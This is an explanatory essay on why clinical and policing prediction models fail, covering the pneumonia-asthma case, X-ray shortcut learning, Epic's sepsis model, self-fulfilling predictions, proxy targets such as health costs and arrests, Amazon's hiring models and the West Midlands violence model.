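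Some odd patterns in these models have no agreed explanation. *Interpretability, Then What?*, a 2022 paper on editing models, describes an additive model of the same data in which risk jumps at about age 86 and drops after 100 to the level of someone thirty years younger. Caruana and colleagues had seen similar changes in their own age curve. They thought the drop was probably not real, because so few patients were that old, but they could not tell whether the jump was an artifact of fitting or a sign that doctors treat very old patients differently. They warn that the curves show only correlations, so readers can use them to find good questions about the data but need other evidence to answer them.

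### What the team decided

According to the 2015 account, the team considered the neural networks too risky to use on patients because they might have faults that nobody would think to test for. For example, pregnant women, like asthmatic patients, might receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The asthma rule was not the reason for the decision, since the team knew several ways to correct a network for it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. The team had not seen the asthma pattern in a network, but assumed that the networks had learned whatever the rule learner had. Someone could have tested this by changing the asthma input and checking how the prediction changed.

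The team therefore went ahead with models it could read, such as logistic regression, and accepted a lower AUC. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number. Inspection led the team to reject one model and repair another. Caruana's 2017 account mentions the rejection but not the logistic regression, so a reader could easily conclude that the team just gave up.

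The team's 2005 paper, which Caruana co-authored, estimates that doctors who followed a neural network's advice would admit 43% of patients instead of 59%, a change it values at $1.479 billion a year for US emergency departments. The paper calls these results preliminary and recommends further trials, but does not mention that the team had earlier withheld neural networks as unsafe.

*A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) used the same 14,199 patients to build a points score for predicting who could go home, now called the Pneumonia Severity Index. The team checked it on 38,039 other hospital patients and on the 2,287 patients in the mixed dataset. In the mixed dataset, 1,575 patients fell into the three lowest risk classes, and seven of them died.

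### Records of treated patients

There is a better argument for giving up the task than the one the team acted on, and it also applies to readable models. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) explains that the models predicted how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but the doctors needed to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Accuracy on the first question does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

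The difference is easy to see in symbols. For patients with inputs x, the recorded risk is a mixture:

P(death | x) = P(home | x) × P(death | x, home) + P(hospital | x) × P(death | x, hospital)

In the main dataset P(home | x) is zero for everyone, so the records contain only the risk in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that any model from these data had really learned to predict "low risk for inpatient mortality". To fill the gap, the 1997 paper explicitly assumes that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This is reasonable for a healthy thirty-year-old but false for a patient whose risk is low because of the hospital care. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns that withholding treatment from such patients may lead to harm.

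The same prediction can still be right for another purpose. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that forecasts deaths to set prices and put money aside for future care. Asthmatic patients do die less often under current care, so correcting the asthma term would make the insurer's forecasts less accurate. Whether the model is at fault therefore depends on its intended use, which nobody can learn by inspecting the model alone. The insurer's forecasts would also fail if hospitals began sending asthmatic patients home.

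### Possible repairs

The quickest response is to edit the model. Caruana and colleagues suggest removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the hospital records cannot show what the new value should be. *Interpretability, Then What?* sets asthma to average risk and calls this conservative, because the risk should arguably be higher. In the invented example, average risk would be 8.8%, less than half the 20% that asthmatic patients face with ordinary care. Deleting asthma from the data and retraining is no safer, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

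Editing also depends on someone noticing the fault, and people are most likely to notice a term that has the wrong sign. If doctors in the example had given intensive care to half of the asthmatic patients instead of 90%, those patients' recorded risk would have been 12.5%, slightly above the 11.1% for other patients. Asthma would have looked mildly harmful, as a doctor would expect, but the model would still have badly underestimated how dangerous ordinary care was for them. Effective treatment can lower the recorded risk of any condition that doctors take seriously, and most of the resulting curves will look normal.

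Another response is to collect data on patients who stayed at home. The team planned to do this with the mixed dataset, by predicting outcomes separately for home and hospital. But doctors had decided who went home, and presumably chose people they expected to do well. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would remove this bias, but the 1997 paper rules it out as unethical because some severely ill patients would end up at home. Even mixed data doesn't show how hospital patients would have done at home. In the 2005 paper, the neural network would have sent 394 test patients home, and only five of them died or had another dire outcome. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the researchers had to assume that these patients would have done equally well at home.

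Causal methods try to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) compares four ways of handling treatment in a prediction model and concludes that only an estimate of the risk without treatment can inform a decision to start it. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) compares an ordinary model with a causal one where the true untreated risk is known. The ordinary model severely underestimates that risk for the people who were treated.

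But causal methods need stronger assumptions than ordinary prediction. The records must include everything important that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome, which is doubtful when a missing value looks the same as a normal one. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) points out that at least some people in the data must also have gone without the treatment. In the invented example, the 20% figure comes from the 100 asthmatic patients who received ordinary care. If doctors had given intensive care to all 1,000, no method could recover that figure from the records.

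This narrows the argument against automation to kinds of patients whom doctors almost always admit. A model trained on the records has no basis for recommending that these patients go home, so the decision should stay with the doctor. When doctors already send some similar patients home and admit others, researchers have a reasonable chance of estimating the risk at home.

Researchers can also test the decision aid without knowing each patient's untreated risk. The 1997 paper proposed giving the aid to some doctors at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This is ethical because doctors can still admit anyone they are worried about. Cooper and colleagues cite a later controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors a mortality model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Such a trial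 supports the use of that model by doctors who can overrule it, but it does not show that every prediction is right. An average over all patients could also hide harm to a small group, such as those with asthma.

Doctors still use the Pneumonia Severity Index in this limited way. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia* recommends home treatment for scores up to 90 and hospital admission for higher scores. It adds that many clinicians would admit patients with low blood oxygen regardless of their score, and that frail or isolated patients may need more support even when their score is low.

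## Patterns that fail in another hospital or another year

Unlike the asthma pattern, many patterns stop working as soon as a model moves to a new hospital, or when the patients and equipment change at the old one. A model that fails at a second hospital may have learned a shortcut, and the data may still contain a usable signal, so the failure alone doesn't show that the data cannot predict the disease.

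### How a shortcut forms

Suppose a team trains a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. A third of the patients have pneumonia at one hospital, which treats very ill people, compared with about one in a hundred at the other. Technicians at each hospital place a different metal marker in the corner of the image, so the marker shows which hospital the image came from and therefore how likely the patient is to have pneumonia. Training strengthens any pattern that reduces errors, so the network learns to use the markers as well as the signs of disease in the lungs. The markers still help on new images from the same two hospitals, so the network scores very well in that test, but they are useless at a third hospital.

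Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table shows the AUC of three networks on held-out images.

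| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two systems' images separately. Most of the difference came from telling the hospitals apart. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about a fifth of the images without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861.

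The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore less alarming than it looks. The network lost an advantage unrelated to lungs, and it still scored higher there than either network trained on a single system. But only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so all the scores in that column are uncertain.

To check whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two systems. When both systems had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on their images and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on their images but 0.641 on Indiana's, so a developer without the Indiana images would have chosen the network that did worse there.

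### Looking for shortcuts in images

One way to look for a shortcut is to train a second network to predict where an image came from. Zech and colleagues' network identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. This proves that the images contain information about their source, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. The experiment with unequal pneumonia rates provided evidence that it does.

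Another test is to mask part of the image and see whether the prediction changes. This works well for a shortcut in one place, such as a marker, but signs of the hospital can be spread across the whole image. Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the corners would not have solved the problem. Even removing everything except the lungs may not be enough. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The second network relied on areas that radiologists also considered important, but the researchers still found bias from the choice of datasets.

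Shortcuts can also form within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers noticed the difference in the images only when they inspected them by hand.

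Developers can test for changes over time with later data from the same place. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues report that a COVID-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of X-rays from the same institution. That set ran eleven months longer than the first, but the two periods overlapped, so time may not fully explain the drop.

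### The COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking the positive and negative images from different collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly.

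The networks did well on new images from these collections but lost half their performance on images from Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Valencian images failed in a similar way on the original collections. The Valencian images all came from one region, but the positive and negative ones still differed in their dates and in the range of hospitals they came from. DeGrave and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted only patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19.

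To find out what the networks used, the researchers made heat maps of the regions that most affected each prediction. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but also the markers and the edges of the image. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, and the positive image's odds fell by a factor of almost 300. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely or never had as large an effect.

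A test at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital, so if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new site, sex will help predict the disease at both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), a systematic review, started with 2,212 studies of COVID-19 models for X-rays and CT scans, and 61 passed its quality screening. None of the models was fit for potential clinical use. The review attributes this to flawed methods and biased data, and recommends ways to correct them. Because the models had similar flaws, their failure is weaker evidence about what is possible than the results of the 160 teams in the Fragile Families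 Challenge, who all worked with the same carefully collected data.

DeGrave and colleagues did not give up on the task either. They suggested collecting images the way hospitals would when using the model, or predicting how severe the signs of COVID-19 are instead of whether the patient has the disease. The second suggestion redefines the task, and *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* (Armato, Drukker and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to predict severity from chest X-rays.

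These image studies are old, and their scores do not measure how well current networks read X-rays. But a more capable network trained on the same collections could still learn the markers, because the shortcut comes from how people assembled the data.

### When doctors' suspicions are the signal

Some shortcuts work at every hospital but are still useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so the tubes appear in many X-rays labelled with the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well wherever doctors use such tubes, but could miss an untreated patient in the emergency department.

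A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, may order blood cultures, a lactate test or antibiotics. The order enters the medical record before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. A model that uses orders as inputs can then raise the patient's sepsis score because the doctor acted, and send an alert about something the doctor already suspects.

The best-known example is Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018. Version 1 was a weighted sum of inputs that included antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model's developers had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the university tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, using a different definition and excluding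 scores produced after clinicians had intervened. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported their result, an AUC of 0.63. Staff would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, a co-author, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis and its onset differently. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, show how much the timing matters. They examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and scored the same model three times with different cut-off points.

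| Predictions included | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

With the earliest cut-off, precision was about equal to the base rate, so the model did no better than flagging patients at random. This cut-off matters in practice because in 85% of sepsis cases, staff had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria.

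The drop could mean that the model depended on the orders, or that the records contained little useful information so early in the stay. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained a simple model without orders, using only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, which is also close to guessing, so a lack of early information was probably a large part of the problem.

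The evaluation method may also have understated both models' performance, because it used each patient's highest score so far. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after 5 hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had much more time to receive a single high score.

### What hospitals did, and the second version

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each hospital system. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. The study did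 not check whether the alerts were correct. The pause was temporary, and Michigan later used the alerts again before replacing the model with Epic's second version.

In 2022 Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model, a collection of decision trees that each hospital system can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. When the researchers set the threshold at each system to find 60% of cases, precision was 13–26%, compared with 7–14% for version 1. The AUC was only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to recognise sepsis.

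This is a large improvement, but the test left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham without showing staff its scores. Its AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis the hospitals had trained it on. But 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among admitted emergency patients, the AUC was 0.75.

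The researchers also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. With the same definition of sepsis, excluding predictions made after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference. Excluding those made after the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75, but a separate measure of precision rose, which suggests that this test covered a different mix of patients. Version 2 still uses medication and procedure records, so hospitals need to keep checking how much it depends on what staff have already done.

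Even a correct early alert may come too late. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, half of the correct alerts at Mass General Brigham came less than 3.4 hours before the recorded onset. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and, on average, wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the same kind of recorded onset. Sepsis may be easier to recognise in a case description than on a busy ward, but the comparison suggests that many alerts would come after a doctor already wanted to treat.

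### Predictions that change the outcome

Acting on a model's predictions can change the outcomes that people later use to judge the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital decides to treat only the patients a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

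Suppose there are 1,000 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but leaves it at 60% for slow-growing ones.

| | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumours | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Slow-growing tumours | 600 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

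The model predicted that patients with fast-growing tumours would do worse. Withholding treatment because of this prediction led to 200 deaths within six months. It also raised the model's AUC, because the deaths made its predictions more accurate.

A model's AUC can also fall because the model is helping patients. If staff give effective treatment to the patients it flags, many of the predicted deaths will not happen, and the AUC will fall. A hospital that watches only the AUC might then switch off a model that saves lives. To interpret a change in AUC, the hospital needs to know who received treatment before the change and who receives it now.

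Checking the predicted percentages does not solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match the outcomes, so that 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. The model in the example was calibrated before the change, but afterwards only 20% of that group survived. The mismatch shows that something changed, but a treatment that saved more patients than expected would also cause a mismatch. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model can stay calibrated after hospitals start using it only if it has no effect on outcomes. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so they do not apply directly to a system like Epic's.

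Successful treatment is unlikely to explain the poor score in the 2021 sepsis study, though they suggest it might explain such scores. Kamran and colleagues note that the study excluded hospitalisations in which the model could send alerts. The tests of version 2 at the four health systems could instead make the model look better than it is. They count a patient as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert can count as correct partly because it prompted those orders. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely, and the silent test at Mass General Brigham avoids the problem.

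No score can show whether patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial among caregivers, like the one the pneumonia team proposed in 1997. Neither 2026 study of version 2 measured whether it reduces deaths.

### When instability counts against the task

A model's failure at a new site is evidence against automating the task only if the signal disappears after developers remove the shortcut and train a new model on data from several sites. They also need to test that model at a site that supplied none of the training data.

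The pneumonia networks pass this test, though not impressively. When Zech and colleagues equalized the rate of pneumonia in the data from both hospital systems, the AUC was about 0.74 on images from those systems and almost the same on images from Indiana. The fault was in the original mix of data, and a modest signal remained after the mix was corrected.

For the COVID-19 detectors, the test is impossible with the original collections because all the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. No method can reliably separate signs of the disease from signs of the source in such data. The images may also contain real signs of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, and it changed the lungs in ways that a radiologist would expect, as well as changing the markers. Only better data could show whether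 those signs are strong enough to use.

Sepsis prediction is harder to judge because the signal is present at each site but differs between sites. Version 2 needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory to find 60% of cases. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Hospitals can deal with such differences by retraining and testing the model locally, if they have enough cases and conditions stay stable long enough. In spring 2020 conditions changed within weeks, so pausing the alerts was sensible, but the reason was temporary.

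A model may also learn nothing stable beyond what clinicians already suspect. It could then score well at every hospital and still be worthless as an early warning, though it might help administrators count cases afterwards. Kamran and colleagues' results looked close to this, since even the model without orders scored only 0.51. The 2026 results for version 2 make that conclusion doubtful, although the studies define sepsis differently. A decision in 2024 to give up on early warning would have been based on two simple models at one hospital.

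## When the recorded outcome is not what the decision is about

A model can perform equally well in every hospital and every year and still predict the wrong thing. Tests on new patients or at new sites compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they don't check whether those outcomes are the right ones to predict. If the record measures something other than what the decision is about, a more accurate model is only better at predicting the record.

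An inspector can examine the target before a model is trained, but can find out which inputs the model relies on only after training. The inspector has to find out who recorded the outcome and why, because people produce hospital bills, criminal charges and job offers for their own purposes. Some cases will have no label, such as loan applicants whom the lender turned down.

Once a model exists, the inspector can check whether people with the same score have the same need. If they do not, the score means different things for different people, however well it predicts the target. This is probably the most revealing check, but it requires a separate record of need.

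### Health costs and illness

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. Its developers trained it on insurance claims, without using race, to predict each patient's medical costs over the next year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors decided about those with somewhat lower scores.

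The algorithm was sound as a predictor of cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the researchers also had diagnoses and test results, which showed that Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure.

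The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest that barriers to care and lower trust in doctors both contribute. The algorithm correctly predicted the lower costs, and the hospital treated lower costs as lower need.

Changing the target corrected much of this disparity, which removing race from the inputs had not prevented. The researchers trained new models on the same inputs. Black patients made up 14% of the patients in the top 3% when the target was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on national data covering 3.7 million patients. Black patients in these data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined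 cost and health cut this excess to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

The new target, a count of illnesses, is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so the remaining gap could be larger than it looks. The count also doesn't show who would benefit most from extra nursing. Still, the new target reduced the bias substantially, using records that already existed. Giving up on automation would probably have been worse for the patients the algorithm had overlooked, because the doctors' own choices corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than the new target did.

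### Arrests and crimes

Crime is a harder case because there is often no better record to use. Police learn of an offence only if someone reports it or an officer sees it, and an arrest also requires an officer to act. The Markup's *Does Predictive Police Technology Contribute to Bias?* (2020) gives the example of officers who step up drug arrests around public housing while ignoring drug use on college campuses.

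If we set wrongful arrests aside, the records for any group of people combine two quantities:

P(arrest | group) = P(offence | group) × P(arrest | offence, group)

Suppose 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and police arrest 60% of the offenders in one and 30% in the other. The records will show arrest rates of 6% and 3%. A model trained on them will rate the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and next year's arrests will match its predictions. But the records would be the same if 6% and 3% of people had offended and police had caught them all, so more arrest data cannot show which explanation is right.

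A second record can sometimes reveal the problem without solving it. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a policing algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland, California. Survey data suggested that Black and white residents used drugs at similar rates, yet the algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people. The survey estimated drug use across whole populations, which was enough to show this mismatch. Unlike the hospital's diagnoses, however, it could not provide a new target for predictions about individuals.

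Self-reports also have gaps. *How common is violence?* (International Journal of Population Data Science) reports that the choice between police records and self-reports affects who appears to commit serious violence and when, and often leads to undercounting among the people most at risk.

Developers can use charges or convictions instead of arrests. A conviction is better evidence that the person committed the offence, but convictions miss more offences and also depend on the decisions of prosecutors and courts. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK Ministry of Justice research project that used convictions to study 274,811 people known to the probation service. It counted offences that resulted in death or serious harm, whatever the offender had intended. This was sensible, since such harm is harder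 to overlook than drug use. Over nine years, courts convicted 4.5% of the men of such an offence. Roughly one in five of the men whom the best transparent model flagged had such a conviction.

The researchers also checked the model for ethnic bias. They compared how often it wrongly flagged people in each group (the false positive rate) and found no clear differences after allowing for conviction rates and other variables. But the test counts a flag as wrong if no court convicted the person. If police and courts pursue one group more readily, more of that group's flags will count as correct, and a test that relies on convictions cannot detect this bias.

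Adding police records of dropped charges and of incidents that led to no charge did not significantly improve the ministry's predictions either. The records came from two forces and covered less than a tenth of the people in the study, so the result is weak evidence about what fuller records could do. Fuller records would also bring their own bias because, as Setchi and colleagues warn, police data can reflect chance encounters with officers.

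This objection is not enough to conclude that police and courts should stop using models, because a judge without a model still reads the defendant's criminal record, and an officer without one still remembers whom colleagues have arrested. The objection is strongest when police use a prediction to send more officers to the same people or places, because the arrests those officers make then become evidence that the prediction was right. It is weaker when the prediction is used to offer people help they can refuse.

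### Amazon's hiring models

Employers have a similar problem with records of past hiring, which show whom recruiters chose, not who would have done the job best. The best-known example comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Amazon set up the team at its engineering centre in Edinburgh in 2014, and it grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and score job applicants from one to five stars. One of the sources said people at the company hoped to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire them.

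The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data were résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models learned to give little weight to skills that most technical applicants listed, such as writing various programming languages, and to favour verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

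By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the captain of a women's chess club, and it marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways.

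The edits treated the problem as a fault in the inputs. Dastin does not say which outcome the models learned to predict. If it was past recruiters' choices, or resemblance to past applicants, deleting a word would not change that outcome. Any other differences between men's and women's résumés, including the verbs, would still help to predict it. Among 50,000 terms there would be many substitutes for the deleted word, and an engineer would have to recognise each one to remove it.

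The models were unreliable as well as biased. The sources said that problems with the data led them to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results "almost at random". A version that treated men and women alike would still have been useless for hiring. A model for a single job in a single location may have had few successful hires to learn from and thousands of terms to choose among. Or the résumés may have contained little information about who would do well. The report gives no scores or test results, so an outsider cannot tell which explanation is right.

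Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Amazon does not seem to have concluded that hiring should stay with humans, though people often cite this case as proof that it should. One source said the company kept a much reduced version of the software for easier tasks such as removing duplicate profiles. Another said it had formed a new team in Edinburgh to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. If both are right, Amazon rejected its 500 models and later returned to the task they were built for. Nothing in the report suggests that the first team had found a better target for the second team to use.

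### The violence model in the West Midlands

The National Data Analytics Solution is a project funded by the UK Home Office and led by West Midlands Police on behalf of several forces. One of its models, Most Serious Violence, was meant to identify people who were about to become seriously violent. The West Midlands Police ethics committee published the project's papers and its own advice, so outsiders can follow how the question changed.

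The original question in National Data Analytics Solution's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019) was which people already known to the police would commit their first offence of most serious violence, using a gun or a knife, in the next 24 months. The model was meant to support early intervention, in line with a government strategy on the root causes of violence. The note described the model as nearly ready for use.

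Both the target, which was a charge, and the inputs depended on police decisions. The inputs included a person's past offences, mentions in intelligence reports and links to people whom police had charged with serious violence. The team left out race and location. But people whom officers watch closely are likely to appear in more intelligence reports and may also be more likely to face a charge, so the model could learn where police focus their attention even without location data.

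The team initially believed that, of every 100 people the model identified as high risk, 54 in the West Midlands and 74 in West Yorkshire would go on to commit such an offence. It then found a flaw in the code. National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee that the model's true precision was "significantly lower". Matt Burgess reported in WIRED that August, in *Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed*, that the precision was below 20 in 100 for both forces.

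An internal reviewer had already examined the method and results. The recommendations in the 2019 note are about the balance of the training data, other types of model and the choice of inputs, and none mentions an error in the code.

### Five versions of the question

After fixing the code, the team tested five versions of the question. They differed in whether the offence had to be the person's first, whether it had to involve a weapon, and whether the weapon had to be a gun or a knife. Each condition reduced precision. Precision improved markedly when the team dropped all of them, reaching between a quarter and a half, depending on the force, according to Burgess. The team chose this version, which asks who will commit any offence of most serious violence, with or without a weapon and whether or not it is their first.

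Some of that improvement probably came from the higher base rate alone, because a broader definition raises the base rate and precision rises with it. If a model flags 20% of future offenders and 0.5% of everyone else, its precision rises from 17% to 44% when the base rate rises from 0.5% to 1.9%.

The real base rate was 1.9% of the approximately 400,000 people in the police data, or roughly 7,600 people. A list of the 100 people at highest risk could therefore include at most 1.3% of them. The team also proposed a larger group at "elevated risk". In its example, at least 600 of the 2,000 people in this group would offend within two years, but 600 is only about 8% of the 7,600.

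When a model works only after its developers change the question, they need to check whether the new answer would still help anyone make the decision. Obermeyer and colleagues also changed a target, but their new target was closer to the decision, which stayed the same. The West Midlands team originally aimed to reach people before their first serious offence, but the new question also counted repeat offenders, which moved the target away from the decision. A list based on the new question could be more precise but less useful. The team acknowledged that many of the people at highest risk had already had a lot of contact with the police, and that in many cases someone had already tried to intervene.

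The team responded by changing the decision as well. Forces already draw up their own lists of people to work with, and the team proposed using the model to prioritize people within those lists. This is a legitimate way to redefine a task, but it raises the new question of whether the model improves on the list.

The evidence came from Project Guardian, the West Midlands force's programme against youth violence and knife crime. The team recreated one month's list from historical data and compared it with the model's elevated-risk group. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

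| | People | Later committed most serious violence | Did so with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole police list | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Also flagged by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not flagged by the model | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

The existing list's rate of 37% was already about nineteen times the base rate. The model seems to add something, but the numbers are too small to be sure. A random draw of 29 names from the list would include 13 or more future offenders about 18% of the time. Officers who worked only with the 29 people the model flagged would also miss 11 of the 24 who went on to offend. The team called the results preliminary and said it would rerun the comparison before using the model.

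Only three of the 100 people the model ranked as highest risk were on the Guardian list. This could mean that the model identifies dangerous people whom the force has overlooked, or that it predicts a different risk from the one Guardian targets. The second explanation seems likely, because the model now covers many kinds of violence by people of any age, while Guardian concentrates on young people and knives.

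### The committee's advice and what followed

Members of the committee had objected to the order of work before they saw these figures. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020) records one member asking why the team had begun exploring other questions, apparently without a clear need, before finding out why the model had failed. The committee asked for more information and advised the team to consider whether police data might lack some of what is needed to predict violence.

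The project came back to the committee on 1 July 2020, at the same meeting where members heard about the abandoned community tension project. Police superintendent Nick Dale told them that the model was now radically different and that early results suggested it was more precise than the force's own process. One member thought it made sense to combine the model with the police list, because the model's accuracy for individuals was clearly very low. Another felt that the team was pushing the project forward "no matter what", and several agreed.

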